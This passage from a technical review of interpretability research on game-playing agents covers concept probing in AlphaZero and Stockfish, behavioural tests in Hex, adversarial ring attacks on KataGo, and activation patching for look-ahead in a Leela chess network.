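McGrath and colleagues compared their scores with three baselines, including a probe on the raw board and a probe on the network before training, when its parameters are random. The raw-board probe shows how much of a concept can be read from the input alone. The untrained network is included because even random parameters turn the 7,616 numbers of the input into 16,384 new ones at each layer, and some of these might happen to help the probe. For many concepts both of these probes score low, so the later rise in scores must come from what the network learned.

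The third baseline replaces the concept with a random number for each position. The probes score zero on it everywhere, which shows that overfitting the training positions doesn't raise their scores. But this check is easy to pass, because the test positions are new and have new random numbers, which no probe of any size could predict.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a harder test for probes on language models. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb may have found grammar in the network, or it may just have memorised that "walk" goes with "verb", as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The same words return in the test data, so a probe that is good at memorising will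 do well. The probe's selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A chess version of the control task could assign a random label to each of the 64 squares, then give every position the label of the square where the side to move has its king. If a probe were 95 per cent accurate on a real concept and 90 per cent accurate on the control task, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and it might have learned the concept by memorising king positions. If it were only 55 per cent accurate on the control task, memorising would be a much less likely explanation.

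Hewitt and Liang found that, on one grammatical task, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This supports using a linear probe for AlphaZero, although the evidence comes from language.

Selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a language model by prompting it scored 74 per cent on a control task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Measuring selectivity this way relies on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels, but the network's representation may make them easy to learn. The king example has the same weakness, because AlphaZero's input has a separate plane for the king, and a weighted sum of that plane can reproduce any label attached to the king's square.

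Selectivity is defined only for labels. For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the examples, retrains the probe, and reports 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task). This equals r² if the errors are squared and the probe trained on shuffled values can do no better than guess the average.

### Concepts and AlphaZero's evaluation

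To relate the concepts to the network's outputs, McGrath and colleagues turned the regression around. They computed the concepts directly from each position and used them to predict AlphaZero's value:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as the value. When the only inputs were the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached the usual piece values after 128,000 steps. Those values are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

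The researchers then used six of Stockfish's scores as inputs. The weights for material and space were reliably different from zero after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility reached that point after 8,000 steps but became important only from 32,000, around the time the probes began to read these concepts well. The weight for imbalance stayed close to zero for nearly all of training. Imbalance is also the concept that probes could read from early layers but not from the last one, which fits the idea that the value does not depend on it directly.

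Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, inferred a similar order of learning from games between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training. He studied these games before he had seen the other results. The version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. He thought the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in king safety.

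The agreement makes the order more believable, but the regression doesn't show how the network computes its value. A weight for king safety means that AlphaZero's value tends to rise with Stockfish's king-safety score when the other five scores stay the same. The network might be computing something else that correlates with king safety.

### Openings in training and in history

If AlphaZero learns human concepts, it might also repeat the history of human chess. McGrath and colleagues tested this on the first move of the game by measuring the variety of choices in bits. An even choice among all 20 legal first moves is 4.32 bits. AlphaZero's policy starts at that value and narrows to an average of 2.86 bits after a million training steps, about as varied as an even choice among seven moves.

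Human players' first moves became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone began with 1.e4, the two-square advance of the king's pawn, and the variety was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had grown to 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally common moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since the historical games come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner.

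Separate training runs of AlphaZero can learn to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black has two main third moves, which experts today consider equally good. In two of four training runs, the final policy gave the knight move Nf6 a probability of about 90 per cent. In the other two, it favoured the pawn move a6 almost as strongly. A strong preference in the policy therefore does not necessarily mean that the move is better.

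AlphaZero learned basic openings quickly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability its policy gave to Black's four most common replies to 1.e4 rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Many concepts became readable from the network at about the same time, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed them to recognise good openings. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because many things improve at once in that part of training.

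### Patterns without labels

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has thought of. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. It describes the 256 activations of each square as a sum of a few shared patterns, called factors:

activations of a square ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₃₆f₃₆

At a given layer, the 36 factors f are the same for every square and position, while the amounts a vary. None of these values may be negative. The researchers fitted the factors on 10,000 positions, then plotted each factor's amounts on the board to see what the factor responded to.

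Some factors had a clear meaning. One marked the squares that a side's diagonally moving pieces could reach. It covered moves of up to three squares in the first layer and longer moves only in later layers. AlphaZero's network passes information between neighbouring squares, so it needs several layers to follow a bishop across the board. This helps explain why the scores for threats rise over the early layers. Another factor, in layer 3, seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges.

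Most factors in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move, remain unexplained. The others were interpreted by looking at examples, and McGrath and colleagues say such an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts without human labels and taught some of them to grandmasters.

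### Labels from Go commentary

Go has no equivalent of Stockfish 8's ready-made list of concepts, so *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its labels from human reviewers' comments. The comments came from about 10,000 games on the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. The 9,524 games on a full-sized board had 458,182 comments. For each of 30 common Go terms, a probe predicted from the activations whether the comment on a position contained the term.

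Tomlin and colleagues probed two policy networks without search. One was from ELF OpenGo, an AlphaZero-style agent, and the other had learned to imitate human games and played at the level of a good amateur. The score is again the area under the curve, which here measures how well positions whose comments contain the word are ranked above those whose comments don't. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
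|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The researchers also wrote rules to detect four board patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls). Probes read these patterns much better than the terms, averaging 0.98 against 0.70 for ELF OpenGo. Much of the gap probably comes from the comments, since a reviewer often won't mention an atari that both players can see, and may mention a ladder that never happened.

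In both networks, the patterns were easiest to read from early layers and the terms from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues think this suggests that later layers encode more abstract ideas, similar to those in the comments. But a comment reflects many things about a position, so a term could be easier to predict from a late layer even if that layer doesn't encode the idea the term names.

Tomlin and colleagues partly address this with two controls. They ran the same test on 60 ordinary words, which were significantly harder to predict than the Go terms, and the Go terms were easier to read from the trained imitation network than from a random one. Yet the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.89 with ELF OpenGo, higher than every term in the table except "pincer". They think the word correlates with certain Go concepts. A probe could similarly predict some Go terms without detecting the concepts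 themselves. Pincers and joseki occur mostly early in the game, so a probe could get a good part of its score from how full the board is.

The two networks' scores also had a correlation of 0.97, although ELF OpenGo is far stronger. The scores may therefore depend more on the words and how reviewers use them than on what each network has learned about Go.

### A comparison with Stockfish's network

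Stockfish 14.1 had both a neural network and the old handcrafted evaluation, so Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) could compare the two on the same 100,000 positions in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. Stockfish's network is not AlphaZero-style and is much smaller than AlphaZero's.

Probing showed that every concept was easier to read from the first hidden layer than from the input. The gain was largest for "winnable", which lowers a position's evaluation in endgames known to be hard to win, and smallest for space. The probe score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly improved.

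Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted the network's evaluation from the handcrafted concepts. They report that the concepts explained less than 50 per cent of its variation, although the Shapley values they list for the individual concepts add up to about 75 per cent. Either figure leaves a good part of the evaluation unexplained by these concepts.

King safety accounted for 0.019 of the r² for the network, compared with 0.086 for the handcrafted evaluation. But in positions where the two evaluations differed on which side was better, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the handcrafted one often overestimated an attack that the network evaluated more realistically. The network seems to assess king safety in a different way, which a probe for Stockfish's definition would largely miss.

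### What a high score supports

If a probe reads a concept well from a trained network, but much worse from the raw board and from a random network, it is reasonable to conclude that training led the network to compute something from which the concept can be read. This may not be the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues note that a probe can't distinguish a concept from a confounder, another property that nearly always occurs with it. The probe's score also doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose a move.

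In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether concepts with higher scores are also more important. They retrained the network of Stockfish 15.1 six times, each time leaving out all training positions with a certain concept, such as those where only one side has a pair of bishops. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal one, and they measured the concept's importance by the loss in rating.

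Leaving out positions where only one side had a queen lowered the rating by 31.6 Elo points. The drop was 21.7 points for the bishop pair and 10.0 for a pair of knights. For a concept chosen to be pointless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, it was 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Probes on the normal network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, though the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Across the six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy correlated with importance at 0.69, but with so few concepts this could be chance.

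Comparing the probe's accuracy on the normal network with its accuracy on the retrained one gave a better guide, with a correlation of 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for a small neural network. This requires retraining the agent for every concept, which is rarely practical for a network of AlphaZero's size. Combining probes with tests of behaviour takes less computation, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) does this for the board game Hex.

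A score also depends on the positions used to compute it. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), which probes a small self-taught chess agent, warns that these positions should resemble those the agent encounters in its real environment. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, while AlphaZero learned from its own. This had the advantage of keeping the positions the same throughout training, so any change in the score had to come from the network. But the scores may not carry over to the kinds of positions AlphaZero reaches in play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), probes detected human concepts in a transformer, a different type of network from AlphaZero's, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but the accuracy dropped significantly in Chess960, a variant that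 shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

A probe that scores well on balanced data can still be of little use for explaining a particular move, because the concept may be much rarer in real games. Suppose a probe is right 95 per cent of the time, both when the concept is present and when it is absent, which gives it a score of 0.9. If the concept occurs in 20 of 1,000 positions from real games, the probe will detect it in 19 of them but also in 49 of the other 980, so nearly three quarters of its detections will be wrong.

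A low score is even harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that the network has. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with a network that compresses a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuilds it almost perfectly. Those numbers must encode whether White has a queen, or the network could not restore the queen. Yet as training went on, the linear probe became worse at detecting the queen from them, while the rebuilt board became more accurate. A small neural network used as a probe tracked the improvement much better.

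## Whether the agent uses the concepts it encodes

Readers of a probing study often conclude that the agent chooses its moves because of the concepts the probes detect. Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. A probe can predict the concept from the activations of some layer.
2. The layer therefore represents the concept itself, not just something that usually occurs with it.
3. Later layers read that representation.
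4. What they read changes the policy or the value.
5. The change is large enough to affect which move the search visits most.

The probe establishes only the first step, and the argument can fail at each of the others. A probe for passed pawns may have found a confounder, such as how few pawns are left. Even if the layer does represent passed pawns, later layers may not use this information, or may use it for something other than choosing a move. KataGo's network, for example, also predicts the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board. According to Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, these extra predictions only speed up training and are not used during play. KataGo could encode a concept just because it helps with these predictions. Finally, the search can select a different move from the one the policy favors.

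A concept is supposed to apply across many positions, so an agent that uses it correctly in familiar positions may still not have it in the sense that a human player does. Researchers have tested this by altering the network and by giving the agent two kinds of positions: ones it can win only by acting on the concept, and ones unlike those in its training.

### Forced positions in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Black tries to build an unbroken chain from the top edge to the bottom, and White from the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and there are no draws. The simplest pattern beginners learn is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both pieces. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

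Charles Lovering, Jessica Forde and colleagues tested an AlphaZero-style agent on nine such concepts in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. Four of them, the bridge and three larger patterns, connect pieces in the middle of the board, and a fifth connects a piece to an edge. Two more, the bottleneck and the escape, are about ladders, in which one player pushes along an edge while the other blocks each step. The defender holds in a bottleneck, but a piece further along lets the attacker break through in an escape. The last two are kinds of cell that a player should leave empty. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already, because that player can answer any intrusion.

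The agent played on a 9 by 9 board with 64 simulations per move, and the researchers examined 21 versions saved during its training. They generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes and another 100 per concept to test behaviour. For each behavioural test, a program placed the pattern on the board, linked it to the player's edges, and gave the opponent a nearly finished chain. In the bridge test, White fills one of the two cells between Black's pieces. Black wins by filling the other cell and loses otherwise.

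The positions had to be forced because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position that the agent was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent that leaves a bridge unfinished in such a position may have other ways to win. Pass rates were indeed lower when the researchers left out the opponent's threat.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven concepts that call for a move. The paper plots the pass rates as curves and gives few exact figures. To pass the tests for dead and captured cells, the agent had to avoid filling them for the rest of the game, and it failed these tests about a quarter of the time. The probes also detected these two concepts less accurately than the others. But the failures don't prove that the agent can't recognise a dead cell, because a wasted move doesn't change the result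 if the game is already won.

The full agent began to improve on the tests before the policy alone did and before the probe scores rose. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts first, and that the network absorbs them as its policy learns to match the search. This is plausible because a search can pass a forced test without representing a bridge. It only has to try the right cell and check against the rules that Black has won. The network receives the board as a plain list of cells and has to learn which ones are neighbours. Evidence of this knowledge appeared in its first layer only after the agent had started to improve on the tests. An agent with search can therefore act on a concept that its network doesn't yet encode.

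The probes also detected short-term versions of a concept best in the final layers and long-term versions best in the middle layers. A concept is short-term if the player can win just by using it, as when a bridge is the last link in a chain, and long-term if the pattern is not yet connected to the edges. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to collect, or that they bear directly on the next move and so appear close to the output. The second explanation would fit a network that uses the concepts, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

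They also acknowledge that they ran no counterfactual study, so they did not show that the agent misplays a bridge when the network fails to recognise it on a particular board. All the tests that call for a move have a similar solution, which is to stop the opponent's nearly finished chain. An agent that had learned only this could pass many of them. The tested agent's success is good evidence that it can play the moves a bridge requires, but weaker evidence that it does so by representing bridges.

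### What altering the network can show

A more direct test is to alter the network's representation of the concept and see whether the agent's move changes, though it is hard to alter only that representation.

The activations that represent a passed pawn may also help represent that the game has reached an endgame, so removing them could change the move even if the agent does not use the passed-pawn concept to choose it. Altering activations can also produce values that no real position would, and the network may then play badly simply because it is damaged. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying activations from another real position.

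An alteration that has no effect can also be misleading, because another part of the network may do the same job. Suppose two parts each detect a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, and each outputs 2 when it finds one. The network scores the forking move as 1 plus the larger of their outputs, so the score is 3. Removing both parts lowers the score to 1, but removing either one leaves it at 3, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

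Strengthening a representation has the opposite problem. If adding a "fork" direction to the activations makes the network choose a fork, that direction can affect the move, but it may be too weak in ordinary play to make any difference.

### One network at different skill levels

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) used ablation to test which parts of a chess network, Maia-3, matter for a given move, and whether they stay the same at different skill settings. Maia-3 learned to imitate human players and plays from its policy without search, so it is not AlphaZero-style. It takes the rating of the player to imitate as an input, so the same network can play like a beginner or a strong player.

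Maia-3 is a transformer, in which components called attention heads can carry information between any two squares. The version Litman studied has 8 layers of 16 heads. He removed each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much this changed the logit of a chosen move, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. He repeated this at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500. The positions came from human games and offered a fork of the enemy king and queen, with 500 positions for each type of forking piece (pawn, bishop, knight and rook).

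To summarise where the important heads were, he calculated a centre of mass:

centre = Σ (layer × change in logit) / Σ (change in logit)

The sums run over all heads and use the absolute value of each change in the logit, with layers numbered from 0 to 7. For example, if removing heads in layers 2, 5 and 7 changes the logit by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the centre is at layer 3. If the last two changes grow to 0.4 each, the centre moves to about 4.3, although removing the head in layer 2 still changes the logit by 0.6.

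Litman found something similar in positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every setting. From the lowest setting to the highest, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for the other pieces. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every setting. Two heads, in layers 5 and 7, contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest setting as at the lowest, and accounted for 30 per cent of the total at the highest.

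To check whether this had to do with forks, Litman moved the enemy king to a nearby safe square, so that the same knight move attacked only the queen. The shift fell from 0.86 to 0.34 layers. When the knight gave check but did not attack the queen, the shift was 0.40. The deeper heads therefore seem to respond to something about the fork itself. But the centre also moved deeper for quiet moves, and by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, so part of the shift has nothing to do with tactics. Greater confidence in the move can't explain this part, because the blunders became less likely as the setting rose.

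The changes in logits show that certain heads affect the score of the forking move, but not whether the network would have chosen another move without them. If removing a head lowered the score of every move by 0.6, the policy would stay the same. The changes also don't show that a head represents forks. Litman has some evidence that the head in layer 5 does, because it often links a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could fork it and another piece, but he presents this only as a candidate interpretation.

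A claim that an agent uses a concept may hold only under the conditions in which it was tested. On the same board and with the same parameters, an attention head that hardly matters for a fork at a skill setting of 700 can be among the most important at 2500. AlphaZero has no skill setting, so this result does not directly apply to it.

### Familiar concepts in Chess960

Chess960 shuffles the starting squares, which makes memorised openings useless. A knight outpost, a secure square for a knight deep in the opponent's half, is as useful in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, so a network that has the concept should recognise outposts in both.

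In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Semyon Lomasov, Judah Goldfeder and colleagues tested this on a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but is closer to amateur level in Chess960. They trained probes for six concepts on positions from a standard test suite, then tested the probes on other ordinary positions and on 240 Chess960 positions (40 per concept) that experts had labelled. The table gives the accuracy of their best type of probe.

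| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advance of the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues put the loss at 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. The losses they list are mostly smaller, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across their three types of probe.

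Another problem with the conclusion is that the errors may come from the probe rather than the network. A probe trained on positions from ordinary chess can learn to rely on features that usually accompany an outpost in that game, such as a typical pawn structure. It will do worse in Chess960 even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games. Training the probes on Chess960 positions would help to separate these explanations. When the researchers did this, accuracy rose for three of the six concepts and fell for the other three. But the probes had only 240 positions to learn from, which may be enough to explain any poor accuracy.

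Accuracy also fell in deeper layers, from 70–85 per cent in the early layers to 50–65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards alien representations, but the network may have already used the concept and discarded it by then, as with AlphaZero's threats score. The network's weaker play in Chess960 is better evidence that some of what it learned doesn't transfer, though it doesn't show which concepts are responsible.

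### Circular groups in Go

Go provides stronger evidence, because the failures there lose games and follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary was also AlphaZero-style, but its search used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo in most games however long KataGo searched.

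| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary wins by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

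David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in 2023 in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so like AlphaZero's it passed information mainly between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. In a line of four stones with one liberty each, the total correctly grows from 1 to 4. In a ring, the total can go round again and count the same liberties more than once. If a ring of twelve stones has only three liberties, a total that goes round twice will reach six, and the group will look much safer than it is.

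If Wu is right, KataGo has a concept that differs from liberties but nearly always gives the same result. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. A probe test on one position from each of 100,000 ordinary games would therefore include fewer than 100 such rings. Even if the network were wrong about all of them, a probe for liberties would still score almost perfectly.

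Wu supports the explanation with edited positions. When he breaks the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement goes away. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in only one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. When KataGo later trained on such rings, the same channels changed in a similar way. These findings help locate the problem but don't show that the channels count liberties. Wu said in 2023 that he was more than 70 per cent confident in the broad explanation but had no direct confirmation of the counting error.

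A later experiment shows that convolution can't be the only cause. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go agent with a transformer, which can pass information between distant points directly. The agent reached the level of top human players, but a new adversary beat it with rings in 78 per cent of games. They suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. The result also fits Wu's other point, that rings are too rare in training.

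### Attempts to repair KataGo

A lack of examples may not fully explain KataGo's weakness against rings, because training on more examples has not removed it. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games has started from positions with rings, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. This stopped the original adversary from winning. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which they trained an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against the adversary. But each time, newly trained adversaries found other rings that worked.

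| Network attacked | Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More than twice as much of it | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, research version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | No convolution | 65,536 | 78% |

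The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of this research by the institute FAR.AI, the adversary that beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games won 27 per cent when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. Another adversary beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits and in 4 per cent at 4,096.

KataGo may encode a cyclic shape and still evaluate its safety incorrectly. The differences in layer 26 suggest that its activations distinguish at least some of these shapes. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these agents "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, but their experiments measured wins.

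A separate weakness shows more clearly that a network can have information without using it. Go's superko rule forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. One adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games, at 512 visits. It set up positions where KataGo gives away two stones and superko then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The network's input marks the moves that superko currently forbids, but Wu reports, in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, that its predictions for these positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule. He thinks the network overgeneralised from ordinary games, where similar shapes are common and the rule almost never matters.

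The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to current networks. In July 2026, KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformers. They describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo models, and the first one joined the public training run in August. Stronger networks don't necessarily judge rings better, and the experiment with the research transformer suggests that changing the architecture alone won't improve that judgement.

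### Human concepts have limits too

One could object that this standard is too high, since human players also have blind spots and nobody says that they therefore lack the concept of a liberty. Wu points out that capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, can be difficult even for professionals who have studied them for a lifetime. The adversary could also practise endlessly against a player that never learned from its losses, which human opponents can rarely do. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compares this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, and doubts that winning this way would really count as beating him.

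Tseng and colleagues call an agent human-robust if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. KataGo fails this test because the ring attack can beat it, while even novices can learn to defend against the attack once someone explains it. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries' rings differed mainly in size, location and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo often failed against the next variant after learning to beat the earlier ones.

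KataGo seems to have a concept of liberties that works for ordinary groups but is unreliable for large rings. Anyone explaining one of its moves by the number of liberties should therefore check whether the groups involved form a ring.

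## Look-ahead within the network itself

Chess players often justify a move by what follows it. A knight sacrifice may be good because the opponent has to take the knight, which lets a rook give mate. An AlphaZero-style agent examines such continuations in its tree search, but its network often gives the sacrifice a high probability before the search begins. The network might be looking ahead, by representing the later moves within a single pass, or it might recognise the sacrifice in some other way. The main evidence on this question comes from one of Leela's networks, running without search.

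### Four ways to find a sacrifice

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the question with a puzzle. White's only winning move is Ng6, a knight move that checks the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving mate.

A network could prefer Ng6 for at least four reasons, which lead to different predictions.

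| Hypothesis | How the network would find Ng6 | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered patterns | Ng6 was right in many similar training positions | The network errs when an unfamiliar detail spoils the combination |
| General heuristics | It favours checks and moves near an exposed king | Information about the rook's later move to h4 has no special importance |
| Look-ahead along one line | It represents Rh4 and raises the probability of Ng6 because of it | Damaging the information about Rh4 makes Ng6 less likely |
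| Search | It represents several lines and compares where they lead | If one winning line is damaged, the network switches to another and its value stays high |

Look-ahead can overlap with heuristics and remembered patterns. A network might follow a line of moves only where a heuristic has suggested it, and a remembered pattern can include squares that matter only later.

Jenner and colleagues claim to have found look-ahead, but they do not claim to have found search. Jenner (2024) explains the difference in a post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the paper. A network might follow a single promising line and, if it turns out badly, fall back on some safe move without examining where that move leads. This would be look-ahead, but arguably not search, because the network never compares two lines.

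### Which puzzles the study used

Jenner and colleagues studied the same 15-layer Leela network as Sandmann and colleagues. It is a transformer with about 109 million parameters, trained on games that an earlier Leela network played with search. At every layer, each square has its own list of 768 activations, as each token (a word or part of a word) does in a language model. The network scores a move from the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on those moves' squares.

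The researchers trained the network a little further until it played equally well from the current position alone, so that they could alter the board without inventing a matching history.

The puzzles came from Lichess. Each has one winning first move and comes with its principal variation. Jenner and colleagues call every ply a move, so in the example the first move is White's Ng6, the second is Black's capture and the third is White's Rh4. Out of 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500, using a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters to filter out the easy ones. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

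1. The weak network gave none of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent.
2. The full network gave each of the solver's moves at least 50 per cent.
3. The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics might solve. The second lets the researchers know which line to look for, since a network that fails a puzzle could be following many different wrong lines. (Sandmann and colleagues later found similar signs of look-ahead on puzzles the network fails.) The third condition leaves only one likely continuation, which is necessary for predicting the third move from the position alone.

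The filters also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, from 47 per cent in the original collection to 83 per cent in the selected puzzles. The reply usually lands there because it captures a sacrificed piece, so the study is largely about sacrifices.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching needs a second board that differs slightly from the first. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that cut the full network's probability for the right move below 10 per cent but hardly affected the weak network's. It also rejected boards that clearly improved the solver's position, since the right move might then lose probability only because a better one had appeared. From the rest, it picked the board that changed the weak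 network's policy least. The difference between the two boards should therefore matter for reasons that the weak network misses.

In the example, the boards differ at h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the king. The procedure is then:

1. Run the network on the altered board and save the activations of every square at every layer.
2. Run it on the original board and record its probability for Ng6.
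3. Run it on the original board again, but after one layer replace the activations of one square, such as h4, with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and measure how much less likely Ng6 has become.
5. Repeat this for the other squares and layers.

The input for h4 is the same on both boards. If the activations at h4 differ, earlier layers must have brought in information from h6. If replacing those activations makes Ng6 less likely, later layers must depend on that information.

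In this example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, as expected, since the boards differ only on that square. In the middle layers the most important square is h4, where the rook will give mate. In the late layers it is g6, from which the network computes the score of Ng6.

To average over puzzles, Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in the log odds of the right move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

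where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. This is enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, which would take 50 per cent down to about 37.

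This is good evidence against heuristics that consider only the current position, because they don't explain why the third move's target square stands out from all the others. It is weaker evidence that the network represents the move Rh4 itself, since the activations at h4 might encode only that the line from there to the king is clear.

A fall of 1.88 also doesn't always change the network's choice. If Ng6 starts at 90 per cent, it falls to 58 per cent and remains the first choice. The effect varies a lot between puzzles. In a podcast interview, *38.3 – Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles showed basically no effect even after the filtering. He thought he could explain many of these cases, but accepted that this might not convince readers.

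The same experiments gave similar results when the researchers measured the network's estimate of winning instead of its policy.

### How information gets from h4 to g6

If the information at h4 affects the score of Ng6, attention heads have to carry it to g6. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much one square receives from the other, for a total of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. Leela's network has 360 heads.

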